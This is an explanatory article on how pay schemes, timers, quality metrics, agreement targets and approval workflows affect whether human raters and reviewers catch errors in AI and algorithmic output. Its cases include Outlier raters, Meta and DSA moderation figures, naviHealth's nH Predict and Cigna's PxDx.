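Data labellers and raters often work as freelancers, and their advertised hourly rates vary widely. According to Tom's Hardware, a reviewer on OpenAI's Project Lily earns over $50 an hour for work the reviewer called "very rote". Eliza Partika, a Californian journalist who rates chatbot answers for the labelling company Outlier, told Nieman Lab that most of her projects averaged $17 to $20. She usually works in 30-minute blocks and called the income "incredibly helpful".

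Other Outlier workers were less content. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than fifty interviews with contractors for Outlier, which Scale AI owns, and for its competitors. John, who was about to start a PhD in Britain, began at $15 an hour. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training. If he earned $15 for every paid hour, he made about $540 for 48 hours, or about $11.25 an hour.

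Unpaid training gives raters a reason to read less of the guidelines. If John had skipped half of the reading, his $540 would have covered 42 hours and his real rate would have risen 14%, to $12.86 an hour. Each time a client changes the rules, a rater who is not paid for reading has to choose again between knowing the current rules and earning more per hour. A rater who skips the update may accept outputs that are wrong under the new rules, even without rushing any task.

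Waiting is often unpaid as well. Some Outlier workers stayed up all night to claim tasks as they appeared. Victoria, the communications expert whose client cut the time per task, told Bianet that the project's workforce tripled around the same time. Her billed work fell from twenty hours a week to a total of three hours over her last two weeks. When tasks are this scarce, someone who finishes quickly has a better chance of claiming the next one. But a rater who expects the queue to be empty, and who is paid for every minute up to the time limit, would earn more by working slowly. The hourly rate alone does not determine whether raters hurry or slow down.

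Some labellers get paid only if someone approves their work. An Outlier worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that they had earned roughly $20 to $30 for about three days of comparing answers from two AI models before the company suspended the account for a policy breach and paid nothing. A teacher with a PhD described a task in which the system flagged two problems to fix before time ran out. The teacher fixed one, couldn't identify the other, and faced losing the whole payment.

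Approval can also make one answer pay better than another. Suppose a task pays $5, and the person approving the work rejects one in five overrides, including correct ones, but only one in fifty acceptances. An override then earns $4.00 on average and an acceptance $4.90. Overrides also usually take longer, so a rater who notices an error has two financial reasons to say nothing. An organisation can check for this problem by comparing how often it refuses to pay for each kind of decision.

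Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions about unpaid work. Its general manager has said that tens of thousands of contributors earned hundreds of millions of dollars in a year and that the platform offers flexible extra income. Bianet reports that Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid time in queues and the misclassification of contractors. The settlement does not prove the claims, but together with the interviews it suggests that the complaints are not isolated.

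### High hourly pay with a timer

Outlier's raters work with a timer on the screen. A rater who needs longer than the allotted time can abandon the task or continue at a lower rate of pay, and on some projects the rater gets nothing if the task is unfinished when the extra time runs out. Google's raters at the outsourcer GlobalLogic had a strict limit of ten minutes per task, according to the article that Casilli reprints.

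The table shows how a time limit changes what a rater on $50 an hour really earns per hour on tasks of different lengths. The limit used, 20 minutes per task, is hypothetical.

| Pay scheme | Task takes 10 minutes | Task takes 20 minutes | Task takes 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage, no limit | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Fixed fee of $16.67 per task | $100 | $50 | $33 |
| Hourly pay that stops at 20 minutes | $50 | $50 | $33 |
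| Half the hourly rate after 20 minutes | $50 | $50 | $42 |
| Nothing for a task that runs over | $50 | $50 | $0 |

With a timer, a rater gains nothing directly by finishing in 10 minutes rather than 20, so pay rewards speed only on long tasks, where hourly earnings fall once a case runs over the limit. For a 30-minute task, hourly pay that stops at the limit pays exactly as much as a piece rate, and the harshest version of the timer pays less than any piece rate. Hard cases are the most likely to run over, and wrong outputs that look right will often be among them.

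If raters lose all pay for a task that runs over its time limit, a higher wage makes the loss bigger. On a 20-minute task, a rater on $15 an hour loses $5 and one on $50 loses $16.67. If the better-paid rater has finished a rating at minute 18 but suspects that one claim in the answer is false, spending five minutes checking it means giving up $16.67 for a correction that may earn nothing. High pay can still attract people who know the subject and give them a job worth keeping. Employers can keep these advantages by letting raters ask for more time and paying the full rate while they use it. If many raters ask, the limit is probably too short.

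### Raters who leave the judging to AI

A rater can also finish before the timer runs out by having a chatbot do the work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. All three said the rules forbid reviewers to use AI, and two said people had lost their jobs over it. One of them saw colleagues use it "all the time". Mercor, which employed two of the three, said its contracts prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

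Contractors who audit other contractors' work check for AI use by looking for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI, and very fast completion. Their instructions forbid AI-detection software as unreliable, and they may not use AI themselves, even Grammarly. They also may not tell a rater why they suspect AI, because that would make AI use easier to hide. This presumably also makes it harder for a wrongly accused rater to respond. These signs mainly help catch raters who paste in AI-written comments. A rater who asks a chatbot which answer is best, waits a few minutes and then clicks a score leaves much less evidence.

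Money doesn't fully explain why raters use AI. It saves effort, but someone on a plain hourly wage earns no more by using it. One contractor who admitted using AI, and shared what they presented as a termination letter, told Cox that they "just needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. A fourth person, who had trained models for various AI companies, either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, in International Business Times Australia, has a fuller quotation in which that person doubted that it made much difference with hundreds of others rating too. These four anonymous accounts don't show how many raters do the same.

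Measured rates of AI use exist for a related kind of work, but they are old. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, used a language model when asked to summarise research abstracts. The estimate was based on keystrokes and a text classifier. A follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky and colleagues, 2023), put the rate at about 30% when workers had no instructions about AI use. Asking them not to use AI and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. Writing a summary is a more obvious job for a chatbot than choosing a score, but chatbots have become far better at both since 2023.

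An AI's rating may be as good as a person's, but it is not an independent check if the AI shares the blind spots of the model it rates. Project Lily aims to make ChatGPT less flattering, so a rater who asks ChatGPT which answer is best may get back the preference the project is trying to change.

Asking several people to judge the same output, the usual remedy for individual mistakes, also fails when they all make the same ones. If three raters judge each output independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If all three copy their answers from the same chatbot, and it is right 80% of the time, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Because the raters who copy always agree, the organisation may think their data is more accurate than the independent raters' data.

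Random answers do a different kind of damage, which depends on how many people rate the same output. Suppose 100 people compare two answers and 70% of careful raters prefer the better one. If 20 of the 100 choose at random, the better answer still gets about 66 votes. If those 20 deliberately choose the worse answer, the better one still gets 56. The fourth contractor was therefore partly right about being outnumbered, but when only one person rates an output, there are no other votes to outweigh a random answer.

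### Who should pay the checker

The clients described so far have at least some interest in honest reviews. A developer that buys ratings to train a model, for example, gets less value from careless ones. The conflict is sharper when the organisation paying for a check would rather not hear about errors, perhaps because each one delays a product launch or adds to a backlog of benefits claims.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat paid for checks on their own pollution. The state required many of them to have a private auditor measure their emissions each year and report to the regulator. The factory chose the auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test another arrangement on 473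 factories over two years. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a fixed fee high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- They sent technical staff to repeat a random sample of each auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

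Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, though the true level was often above it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a violating factory as compliant. Factories responded by cutting their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with the worst polluters making most of the cuts.

The researchers tested the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Unlike many reviewers, the auditors could measure pollution properly but had a reason to report a lower number. A labeller who misunderstands emissions categories would miss the same errors no matter who paid. This may be why pay for accuracy could help in Gujarat even though most bonus experiments with AI output found little effect. The Gujarat result applies best to reviewers who can recognise an error but would suffer for reporting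 it.

Random assignment is the easiest measure to carry over. A company that uses two outsourcers can split cases between them at random, which stops managers from sending the awkward ones to the more lenient firm and makes the two firms' results comparable. Under central payment, the team that wants the model's output approved neither pays the reviewers nor decides whether to renew their contract. In a benefits office, the department that handles appeals could hold the budget for checking, since it has to deal with the errors that reviewers miss.

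The repeat measurements used in Gujarat are harder to copy when checking AI output. Technical staff there could take another sample from a chimney, but two careful moderators may disagree about whether a post is satire. Rechecks are more convincing when the output has a definite answer, such as an applicant's income, and the person doing them should not see the first decision. The Gujarat reports also went to a regulator that could act on them, and an honest report may change nothing if nobody who receives it can do so.

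Careful rechecking also costs more than the small sample size suggests. In the Austin example, a 5% sample of 600 posts is 30 posts a shift. Rechecking them at the moderators' own pace of 48 seconds each takes 24 minutes and costs $20 at the $50 hourly rate. If a careful check takes three minutes per post, the cost rises to $75, almost a fifth of the $400 cost of the shift. A client that budgets only $20 will get a second hurried look, which is likely to miss many of the same errors.

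## Performance metrics and the errors they leave out

Managers usually calculate a quality score from rechecks of each reviewer's work and consider it alongside the reviewer's speed and output. *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from the Trust and Safety Professional Association, defines many of the measures that moderation teams use. It warns that companies often use the same name for different measures, so anyone comparing two outsourcers has to ask how each one calculates its numbers.

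### Handling time and cases per shift

Handling time and the number of closed cases are easy to collect because they come straight from software logs. Both reward quick decisions. A reviewer can meet a target for either by only glancing at cases or by choosing ones that are quick to close. According to TSPA, a closed case may have needed no review, for instance because the user had already deleted the post. A reviewer who can pick from the queue can fill much of a shift with such cases. Escalating a long case also keeps the reviewer's own handling time short, but it increases the total time spent on the case because a specialist then has to look at it.

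Averages can hide skipped checks. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each of nine cases and ten minutes on the tenth averages 78 seconds per case, the same as a colleague who spends 78 seconds on every case. TSPA recommends comparing averages only where the reviews are broadly similar. Even then, neither metric detects errors of any kind, because neither depends on whether the decision was right. Pressure to improve these metrics most reduces the detection of errors that take time to find.

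Response time, the time from a user's report to a decision, can also leave out slow cases. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives a median of 9.2 hours for acting on users' notices of illegal content in the EU. When a notice lists several posts, Meta counts only the time to its first action. If it acts on one post within 24 hours and on another after seven days, the notice counts as 24 hours.

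### How a quality score trains reviewers to predict the auditor

Missing a quality target, such as the 95% that moderators in India and at Accenture reported, can cost a reviewer their job.

A correct decision raises a reviewer's score only when the auditor agrees with it. Suppose a moderator is confident that a flagged post is satire and that the rules allow it, but past feedback shows that the auditor upholds the flag on 70% of such posts. A moderator worried about the target will remove the post, because that is more likely to match the auditor's decision. In general, a reviewer who has recognised a wrong output raises their expected score by rejecting it only if the auditor would catch that error more than half the time. An auditor who has a minute per case and can see the model's answer may well catch subtle errors less often than that.

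This can happen even when reviewers act in good faith. Each week's feedback shows them which decisions lost points, and they adjust. Some of what they learn is right, but they also pick up the auditor's mistakes. A score can therefore rise from 93% to 97% without the reviewer catching any more of the model's errors. It would help if auditors judged cases without seeing the model's output or the reviewer's decision. It would also help to let reviewers take disputed cases to a policy specialist and to count how often the specialist sides with them.

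A combined score also gives different kinds of mistakes equal weight. TSPA separates false positives, false negatives, wrong selections and technical errors. If all four count the same, a reviewer can raise their score by learning which label the auditor expects, which is easier than spotting more threats. TSPA notes that when someone faces an imminent risk of serious physical harm, accepting several false positives to avoid one false negative may be worthwhile, even if the overall quality rate falls.

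### Fifty audited decisions a week

A quality score can fail even when the auditor is always right. Suppose the auditor checks 50 of a reviewer's decisions each week, chosen at random, and the model is wrong in 2% of cases. The sample contains one wrong output on average, but the chance that it contains none is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

In 36% of weeks, the score provides no evidence of whether the reviewer catches errors. Another 37% of weeks contain exactly one wrong output, so the measured detection rate in those weeks can only be 0% or 100%.

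With a 95% target, a reviewer passes if they make at most two mistakes in the 50 decisions. Someone who approves everything fails only when the sample includes three or more wrong outputs, which happens in about 8% of weeks. A thorough reviewer who catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 4% of correct outputs fails in 37% of weeks, almost entirely because of the false alarms. A manager who used these scores to decide whom to retrain would therefore pick the thorough reviewer more often than the one who approves everything.

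The remedy is to audit more of the outputs that are likely to be wrong, such as those with low model confidence or those in categories where users often appeal successfully. Suppose a tenth of all outputs are flagged this way, and 14% of these are wrong, compared with 0.67% of the rest. The overall error rate is still 2%. If the auditor checks 40 decisions from the flagged tenth and ten from the rest each week, the sample contains 5.7 wrong outputs on average, and it contains none in only about one week in 450.

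| Share of weeks in which the reviewer meets the 95% target | Random audit | Audit of likely errors |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 92% | 6% |
| 80% detection, 4% false alarms | 63% | 44% |

The thorough reviewer now does much better than the one who approves everything, but still fails more often than not because the sample is harder. Reporting detection and false alarm rates separately each quarter would be better than using a combined score. Thirteen weeks of these audits contain about 74 wrong outputs, compared with 13 in random audits, which cuts the standard error of an 80% detection rate from 11 percentage points to under five.

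This precision applies mainly to the kinds of error the signal can find. Of the 20 errors in 1,000 outputs, 14 are in the suspicious tenth and six are in the rest. If the reviewer catches 75% of the errors in the suspicious group, they could catch anywhere from 52.5% to 82.5% overall, depending on how many of the other six they catch. A reviewer who gets ten ordinary cases a week will get one with an error about every 15 weeks, so a manager has to pool the results for ordinary cases across the team or use planted errors.

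### Agreement when everyone has seen the same suggestion

TSPA defines "consistency" as how often reviewers who see the same content reach the same decision. Reviewers score well on this metric by giving the answer that others will give. When they all see a model's suggestion, the easiest way to do that is to accept it.

In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. Two reviewers who approve everything agree on all of them. If reviewers make mistakes independently, two who each catch 40% of the errors and wrongly flag 2% of correct outputs agree on about 94% of outputs, and two who each catch 80% and wrongly flag 4% agree on about 91%. A manager who ranked these pairs by agreement would put the pair that catches no errors first and the pair that catches the most last.

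Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance. It ranks the two checking pairs correctly, at about 0.18 and 0.38, and is undefined for the pair that approves everything. But it does not correct for agreement that arises because both people saw the same suggestion. Suppose two reviewers raise no false alarms, catch the same 20 errors and accept the same 30 because the model's explanations persuaded them. Their kappa is 1, the highest possible value, even though they missed 60% of the errors.

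A manager can find out how much of the agreement comes from the AI's suggestion by having reviewers decide a sample of cases without seeing it. If agreement is 95% when reviewers see the suggestion and 75% when they don't, the suggestion probably accounts for much of the difference. Some of the lost agreement may have been correct, since a good suggestion also leads people to the right answer, so experts still need to settle the disputed cases.

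Companies can also make decisions consistent by copying them. When Facebook receives duplicate notices about illegal content in the EU, it applies the original reviewer's decision to all of them to avoid conflicting outcomes. This treats the people who sent the notices equally, but if the original decision was wrong, copying it repeats the mistake without lowering the consistency rate.

### Known-answer items and escalations

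Data-labelling projects often mix in items that experts have already labelled and score reviewers on those. If the experts were right, this avoids rewarding reviewers for copying one another. But reviewers who learn to recognise these items can score well without checking the rest of the queue. If the pool has 200 items and a reviewer gets ten a day, they could see all of them within four working weeks, and colleagues can share the answers sooner. Some items are also easy to spot because they are old, such as one about last year's news in a queue of fresh posts.

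Known-answer items also tend to be cases on which the experts agreed. A high score may therefore be a poor guide to how well a checker handles ambiguous cases, or new kinds of model error that nobody knew of when choosing the items. If 98% of the items show a correct model output, as in the live queue, the score has the same weakness as the random audit, because a checker could earn 98% by accepting every suggestion.

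The escalation rate is the share of cases that a reviewer passes to a specialist. Limiting it rewards reviewers for deciding alone. If a reviewer is unsure about 15 cases in 100 but may escalate only five, they have to guess on the other ten, and if 70% of the guesses are right, three will be wrong. The limit hides these errors because the log doesn't distinguish guesses from confident decisions. Without a limit, a reviewer with a quota can escalate long cases without checking them. Looking at what specialists do with escalated cases is more useful than counting them. If specialists decide most of a reviewer's escalations in a few seconds, the reviewer may need training, and if specialists often disagree among themselves, the rule is probably unclear.

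### Meta's precision measure

Platforms publish metrics with similar gaps. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines precision as the share of the content Meta acted on that broke its rules. Meta estimates it by relabelling a sample of that content, sometimes with two people and a third to break ties. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, which means about 9% of actions on Facebook were mistakes.

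The sample excludes harmful posts that stayed up, whether the software missed them or flagged them and a moderator wrongly cleared them. Suppose users upload 1,000 harmful posts, and a platform removes 800 posts with 91% precision. It removes 728 harmful posts and leaves 272 up. If it instead acts only on the 400 posts it is surest about, with 99% precision, it removes 396 harmful posts and leaves 604 up. Precision rises by eight points, but the number of harmful posts left up more than doubles. Meta describes precision as a measure of over-enforcement.

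The choice of denominator also affects how large the problem looks. Meta reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content produced in a quarter (*Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, 2026). It had earlier reported removing less than 1% of all content for any violation (*Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, 2025). If a platform removes 1,000 of 100,000 posts, 90 of them by mistake, the mistakes are 0.09% of all posts but 9% of removals. The larger percentage is the relevant one for a manager judging the quality of enforcement decisions.

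Meta tracks missed violations with a separate measure, prevalence, which reflects how often people view violating content. On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content was 0.20% to 0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. This measure also depends on human judgment. The prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, but Meta attributed the change to better reviewer training and workflows, which altered how reviewers labelled the samples.

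In March 2026 Meta said that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools in measuring prevalence. The next report showed less nudity on Facebook and credited language models with closing gaps in enforcement. Better enforcement may explain the drop, but some of it could also come from the new way of measuring. If the AI that labels the samples misses the same kinds of violations as the AI that enforces the rules, the metric won't count them.

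### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the figures on automated moderation that eight platforms reported under the EU's Digital Services Act for the second half of 2025, the first period with a standard format. Recall is the share of violating content that the software identifies. The YouTube results in the table are for users' content, which YouTube reports separately from ads.

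| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

YouTube's figures are an extreme case of high accuracy with almost no detection. If all three figures come from the same sample, about 1.1% of the items broke the rules, and the software identified fewer than two violations per 100,000 items. Software that flagged nothing would have had the same accuracy to the nearest hundredth of a percentage point. YouTube sends most flagged videos to a person, so recall may be low because it counts only the violations that software acted on alone.

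TikTok's figures imply a very different sample, in which about 96% of the items broke the rules. Its recall is also 93.8%, the same as the share of violating content that its systems acted on without human review in that period. TikTok may therefore have calculated recall only among violations that somebody had already found, which would leave out any that both software and people missed. Snapchat's three figures cannot describe a single set of decisions, because precision of 94% and recall of 95% would make accuracy at least 89%, which is more than Snapchat reports. They may be averages across different systems. The figures in the table are not comparable enough to rank the platforms.

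Overall figures can also hide the software's poor performance in a particular language. The rules require separate figures for all 24 official EU languages, but only Facebook and Instagram provided them. X covered seven languages, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead.

The figures describe software, so they do not measure whether reviewers catch its mistakes, but they give a sense of how many mistakes nobody checks. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today (2026). If the software's precision was still 97.6%, about 2.3 million of those automated removals were wrong.

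Appeals uncover some of these errors. Users contested 165 million moderation decisions over two years under the Act, and platforms overturned 30% of them, according to Commission figures reported by Agence Europe (2026). People are probably more likely to appeal when they think they have a case, so 30% isn't the error rate for all decisions. A low overturn rate wouldn't show that errors are rare either, since TSPA notes that users may have given up appealing.

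### Why managers want speed and consistency

Managers have good reasons to track how quickly moderators work. Ofcom's *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023) explains that flagged posts often stay online until a moderator reviews them, and that more people see them in the meantime. A careful decision on a violent video does much less good if most of the audience has already watched it. Managers also want consistency, because two users who post the same joke deserve the same treatment, whichever moderator they get.

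In 2023 and 2024, Shulruff and Menking interviewed 47 current or former trust and safety professionals for *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (2026). Most were or had been managers or directors. One said that content detection should keep pace with uploads. An investigator wanted policies applied "equally and fairly" to everyone, including people accused of abuse. Another had seen colleagues rush to an answer and then have to reverse it. The paper mentions quotas and accuracy requirements only when reviewing earlier research, so it helps explain what managers are trying to achieve but provides no evidence on whether their targets work.

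Reviewing the most-viewed posts first can reduce the harm done while posts wait, sometimes by more than shortening reviews does. TSPA notes that most of the response time is usually spent in the queue. Suppose 100 flagged posts are waiting for one moderator, who takes three minutes on each. Ten of the posts get 5,000 views an hour and the other 90 get 50. If the moderator takes them in random order, they collect about 138,000 views in total before their reviews are finished. Halving the review time cuts that to about 69,000. Reviewing the ten popular posts first, still at three minutes each, cuts it to about 26,000.

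Halving the review time as well would prevent another 13,000 views. But if the moderator hurries and wrongly clears one of the popular posts, that post will get 13,000 more views in under three hours. Platforms already sort their queues. Facebook's software, for example, ranks content for review by its severity, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. Sorting works only as well as these predictions, and it leaves lower-ranked posts waiting longer, so a platform also needs enough reviewers to reach them.

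### A set of metrics for both aims

An organisation can pursue speed and consistency without pushing reviewers to skip checks if it applies each metric to the people who can improve it honestly. The following set would do this for a moderation queue:

| Metric | Purpose | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Response time by severity, including the slowest tenth of cases | Limits harm while posts wait | Managers who set staffing and queue order |
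| Average handling time by type of case | Predicts how many reviewers the queue needs | Planners |
| Detection and false alarm rates from audits of likely errors | Shows whether reviewers catch mistakes | Reviewers, over a quarter or longer |
| Agreement on cases decided without the model's suggestion | Tests whether users get equal treatment | People who write the rules and train reviewers |
| Prevalence in a random sample of all content | Finds violations that nobody flagged | The platform |

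Prevalence takes the most work to measure of these metrics because violations are rare. At a rate of 0.2%, a random sample of 10,000 items contains about 20 violations. A smaller platform could measure prevalence once or twice a year and spend more of its auditors' time on likely errors.

Managers should read the speed and detection figures together, because only the detection rate can show whether faster reviewers have found a better way of working or are rushing. A quality score based on 50 random decisions a week might not reveal rushing for months. If reviewers are rushing, the manager can add reviewers or limit the number of cases. Raising the quality target would mostly give reviewers another reason to work out what the auditor wants.

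## Authority to refuse a model's output

A reviewer who finds an error must also be able to act on it. In the benefits office, the applicant will still get a mistaken refusal letter if the caseworker who spots the error can't hold the letter back, or can do so only by missing a target. Authority to refuse consists of five powers, and a reviewer may have only some of them.

### Five powers

| Power | Example in a benefits office | Likely result without it |
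|---|---|---|
| Reject one output | The caseworker sends back a letter with the wrong income | The wrong letter goes out |
| Skip a case beyond one's competence | The caseworker passes on a file that depends on foreign pension law | The caseworker guesses |
| Escalate | The caseworker asks a specialist whether a payment counts as income | Colleagues answer the same question differently |
| Stop a failing queue | The caseworker halts the drafts after a faulty software update | Reviewers fight the same fault one letter at a time |
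| Do all this without losing pay or standing | The caseworker keeps the same pay and rating in a week with many rejections | Reviewers avoid using the other four powers |

Rejecting outputs one by one is a poor substitute for stopping the queue. Suppose an update makes the model count every insurance payment as income, causing errors in 50 of the 1,000 letters it drafts each day. If caseworkers catch 60% of these, 20 wrong letters still go out every day, or 200 over the ten working days it takes to repair the model. Stopping the whole queue would keep those letters from going out but would also delay 950 correct ones a day. It would be more useful to let caseworkers hold back only the files that contain an insurance payment.

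A reviewer's rejection also has to take effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection but leaves the system able to act, from a gate, which can prevent the action. The two can look the same to the reviewer, who clicks "Reject" in either case. A manager can tell them apart by rejecting a harmless test case and checking whether the system still carries out the action.

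### Written reasons for a rejection

An employer can grant all five powers and still make them laborious to use, for example by requiring an explanation only when the reviewer disagrees with the system. The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool recommends steps for officials to take in immigration enforcement. The Guardian reported in November 2024, based on training manuals, that officials who rejected a recommendation had to write an explanation and tick boxes giving their reasons, while those who accepted it only had to click one button.

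The Home Office told the newspaper that the tool was rules-based rather than AI, because it did not learn from data, and that a person remained responsible for each decision. The manuals are good evidence of how the screen worked, but they don't show how many recommendations were wrong or how many of those officials accepted.

The more errors a model makes, the more time careful reviewers spend explaining rejections. Suppose a caseworker decides 60 cases a day at six minutes each, and every rejection takes another four minutes to explain. If the model is wrong in 5% of cases, a caseworker who catches every error spends 12 minutes a day on explanations and closes about two fewer cases. At an error rate of 20%, the explanations take 48 minutes, enough time for eight cases. Under a daily quota, careful reviewers would therefore look slower as the model's error rate rose.

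Other reviewers face similar imbalances. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment had to do extra typing, and US patent examiners must give reasons only when they reject an application.

Employers have good reason to ask for explanations, because engineers need them to repair the model and officials shouldn't be able to overrule a recommendation on a whim. But an employer can collect similar information without making rejection slower, by asking for the same piece of evidence whichever way the reviewer decides. The benefits caseworker could enter the monthly income shown in the bank statements before seeing the model's figure. Accepting and rejecting would then take about the same time, and nobody could complete the form by copying from the draft.

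### Targets for agreeing with the model

A target for agreement puts a ceiling on the detection rate. If reviewers must accept at least a share $A$ of outputs and the model error rate is $e$, then

$$d \le \frac{1-A}{e}$$

where $d$ is the detection rate. With a 99% agreement target and a 5% error rate, reviewers can reject only one output in 100, so they can catch at most 20% of the errors even if they never raise a false alarm. At an error rate of 10%, the ceiling is 10%.

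The best-known dispute over such a target involves naviHealth, a company owned by the US insurer UnitedHealth that manages patients' care after they leave hospital. Its nH Predict tool makes a statistical estimate of how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility by comparing the patient with earlier ones. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported, from internal documents and interviews, that managers had told staff to keep stays within 3% of the predicted length and later tightened this to 1%. Staff who missed the target risked discipline, according to STAT.

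Suppose a care coordinator has 50 patients with a predicted stay of 20 days each, or 1,000 days in total. If the 1% target applies to the whole caseload, it allows ten extra days. Two patients who each need another week would put the coordinator over the limit unless others went home early. The coordinator might be able to justify both extensions but would still miss the target.

Patients and the families of deceased patients are suing UnitedHealth and naviHealth, alleging that the companies used the nH Predict tool in place of doctors to deny care. A spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's health services business, has said that the tool is not used to make coverage determinations, according to *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, from the trade publication Becker's.

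The case may eventually show how staff incentives worked. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents from as far back as November 2017 about performance evaluations, pay and discipline for care coordinators and medical directors. UnitedHealth had produced evaluation and pay documents only for the medical directors involved in nursing-facility claims. The magistrate judge ruled that the documents on coordinators were also directly relevant, but she did not require the disciplinary records of every naviHealth employee. She also ordered the company to produce documents about its internal AI Review Board's oversight of nH Predict.

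The same order cites a US Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That timing is consistent with pressure on staff to follow the prediction, but it doesn't establish that the extra denials were wrong or that a target caused them. The judge deferred the dispute over whether nH Predict decides coverage. At a hearing on 1 September 2026, she gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert witnesses, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). No court had ruled on the central allegations by then.

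### Raters who may not skip

Reviewers need to be able to skip a case when they lack the knowledge to judge it. TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that Google had changed the rules for contractors at GlobalLogic who rated answers from Gemini, a large language model. Under the earlier guidelines, raters were supposed to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for instance in coding or mathematics. Under the new ones, they were not supposed to skip prompts that needed specialised knowledge, but to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked expertise. They could still skip a task if the prompt or answer was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form.

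Google said that raters also gave feedback on style and format, and that their ratings did not directly affect its algorithms but helped measure performance in aggregate. A rater with no medical training can judge whether an answer about chemotherapy is clear, but that rating becomes misleading if someone combines it with others as a measure of accuracy. Suppose specialists can correctly classify 90% of medical answers as accurate or inaccurate, and other raters can classify 55%. The other raters would then misjudge 35 more of every 100 answers than specialists would. The note about expertise keeps these errors out of the accuracy measure only if someone reads it and excludes those ratings.

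Even where reviewers may skip tasks, the pay scheme can discourage it. Suppose a rater earns $5 per task and spends four minutes reading an answer before realising that checking it requires a chemist. Skipping the task earns nothing, while guessing takes perhaps two more minutes and earns $5. Paying $1 for a skip would cover some of the reading time, but guessing would still earn $4 more. A rater paid by the hour loses no pay by skipping. A manager worried that hourly raters will skip everything difficult can give a sample of the skipped tasks to other raters with the same background and see whether they struggle.

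### Fifty denials with one click

In the cases so far, refusing took extra work, carried some risk or was against the rules. Doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, appear to have had the formal power to refuse but not the time to use it. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna listed the tests and treatments it accepted for particular illnesses. When a claim didn't match the list, the system marked it for denial and sent it to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, to sign. PxDx is a simple rule rather than a model that learns from data, and Cigna (2025) denied in its answer to a lawsuit that it is even an "algorithm".

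Cigna doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, according to internal records that the reporters saw. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 denials took ten seconds. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, which is two months of full-time work for about 78 doctors.

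A rule can work as designed and still produce wrong denials, because the patient's file may contain a good reason for a test that isn't on the rule's list of accepted reasons. Nick van Terheyden's doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay for the $350 test, saying it was medically unnecessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer then found that the test had been justified, and Cigna paid. According to former employees, doctors who signed PxDx denials did not see patient records, so they couldn't have found the reason for the test.

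Former executives said Cigna wanted a cheap way to deny claims because a conventional denial, with a nurse and then a doctor looking at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests. Cigna had therefore paid many small claims without reviewing them. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. At $200 each, the reviews would have cost almost $3.6 million, more than the saving, so the plan made financial sense only if a doctor's review cost much less than usual.

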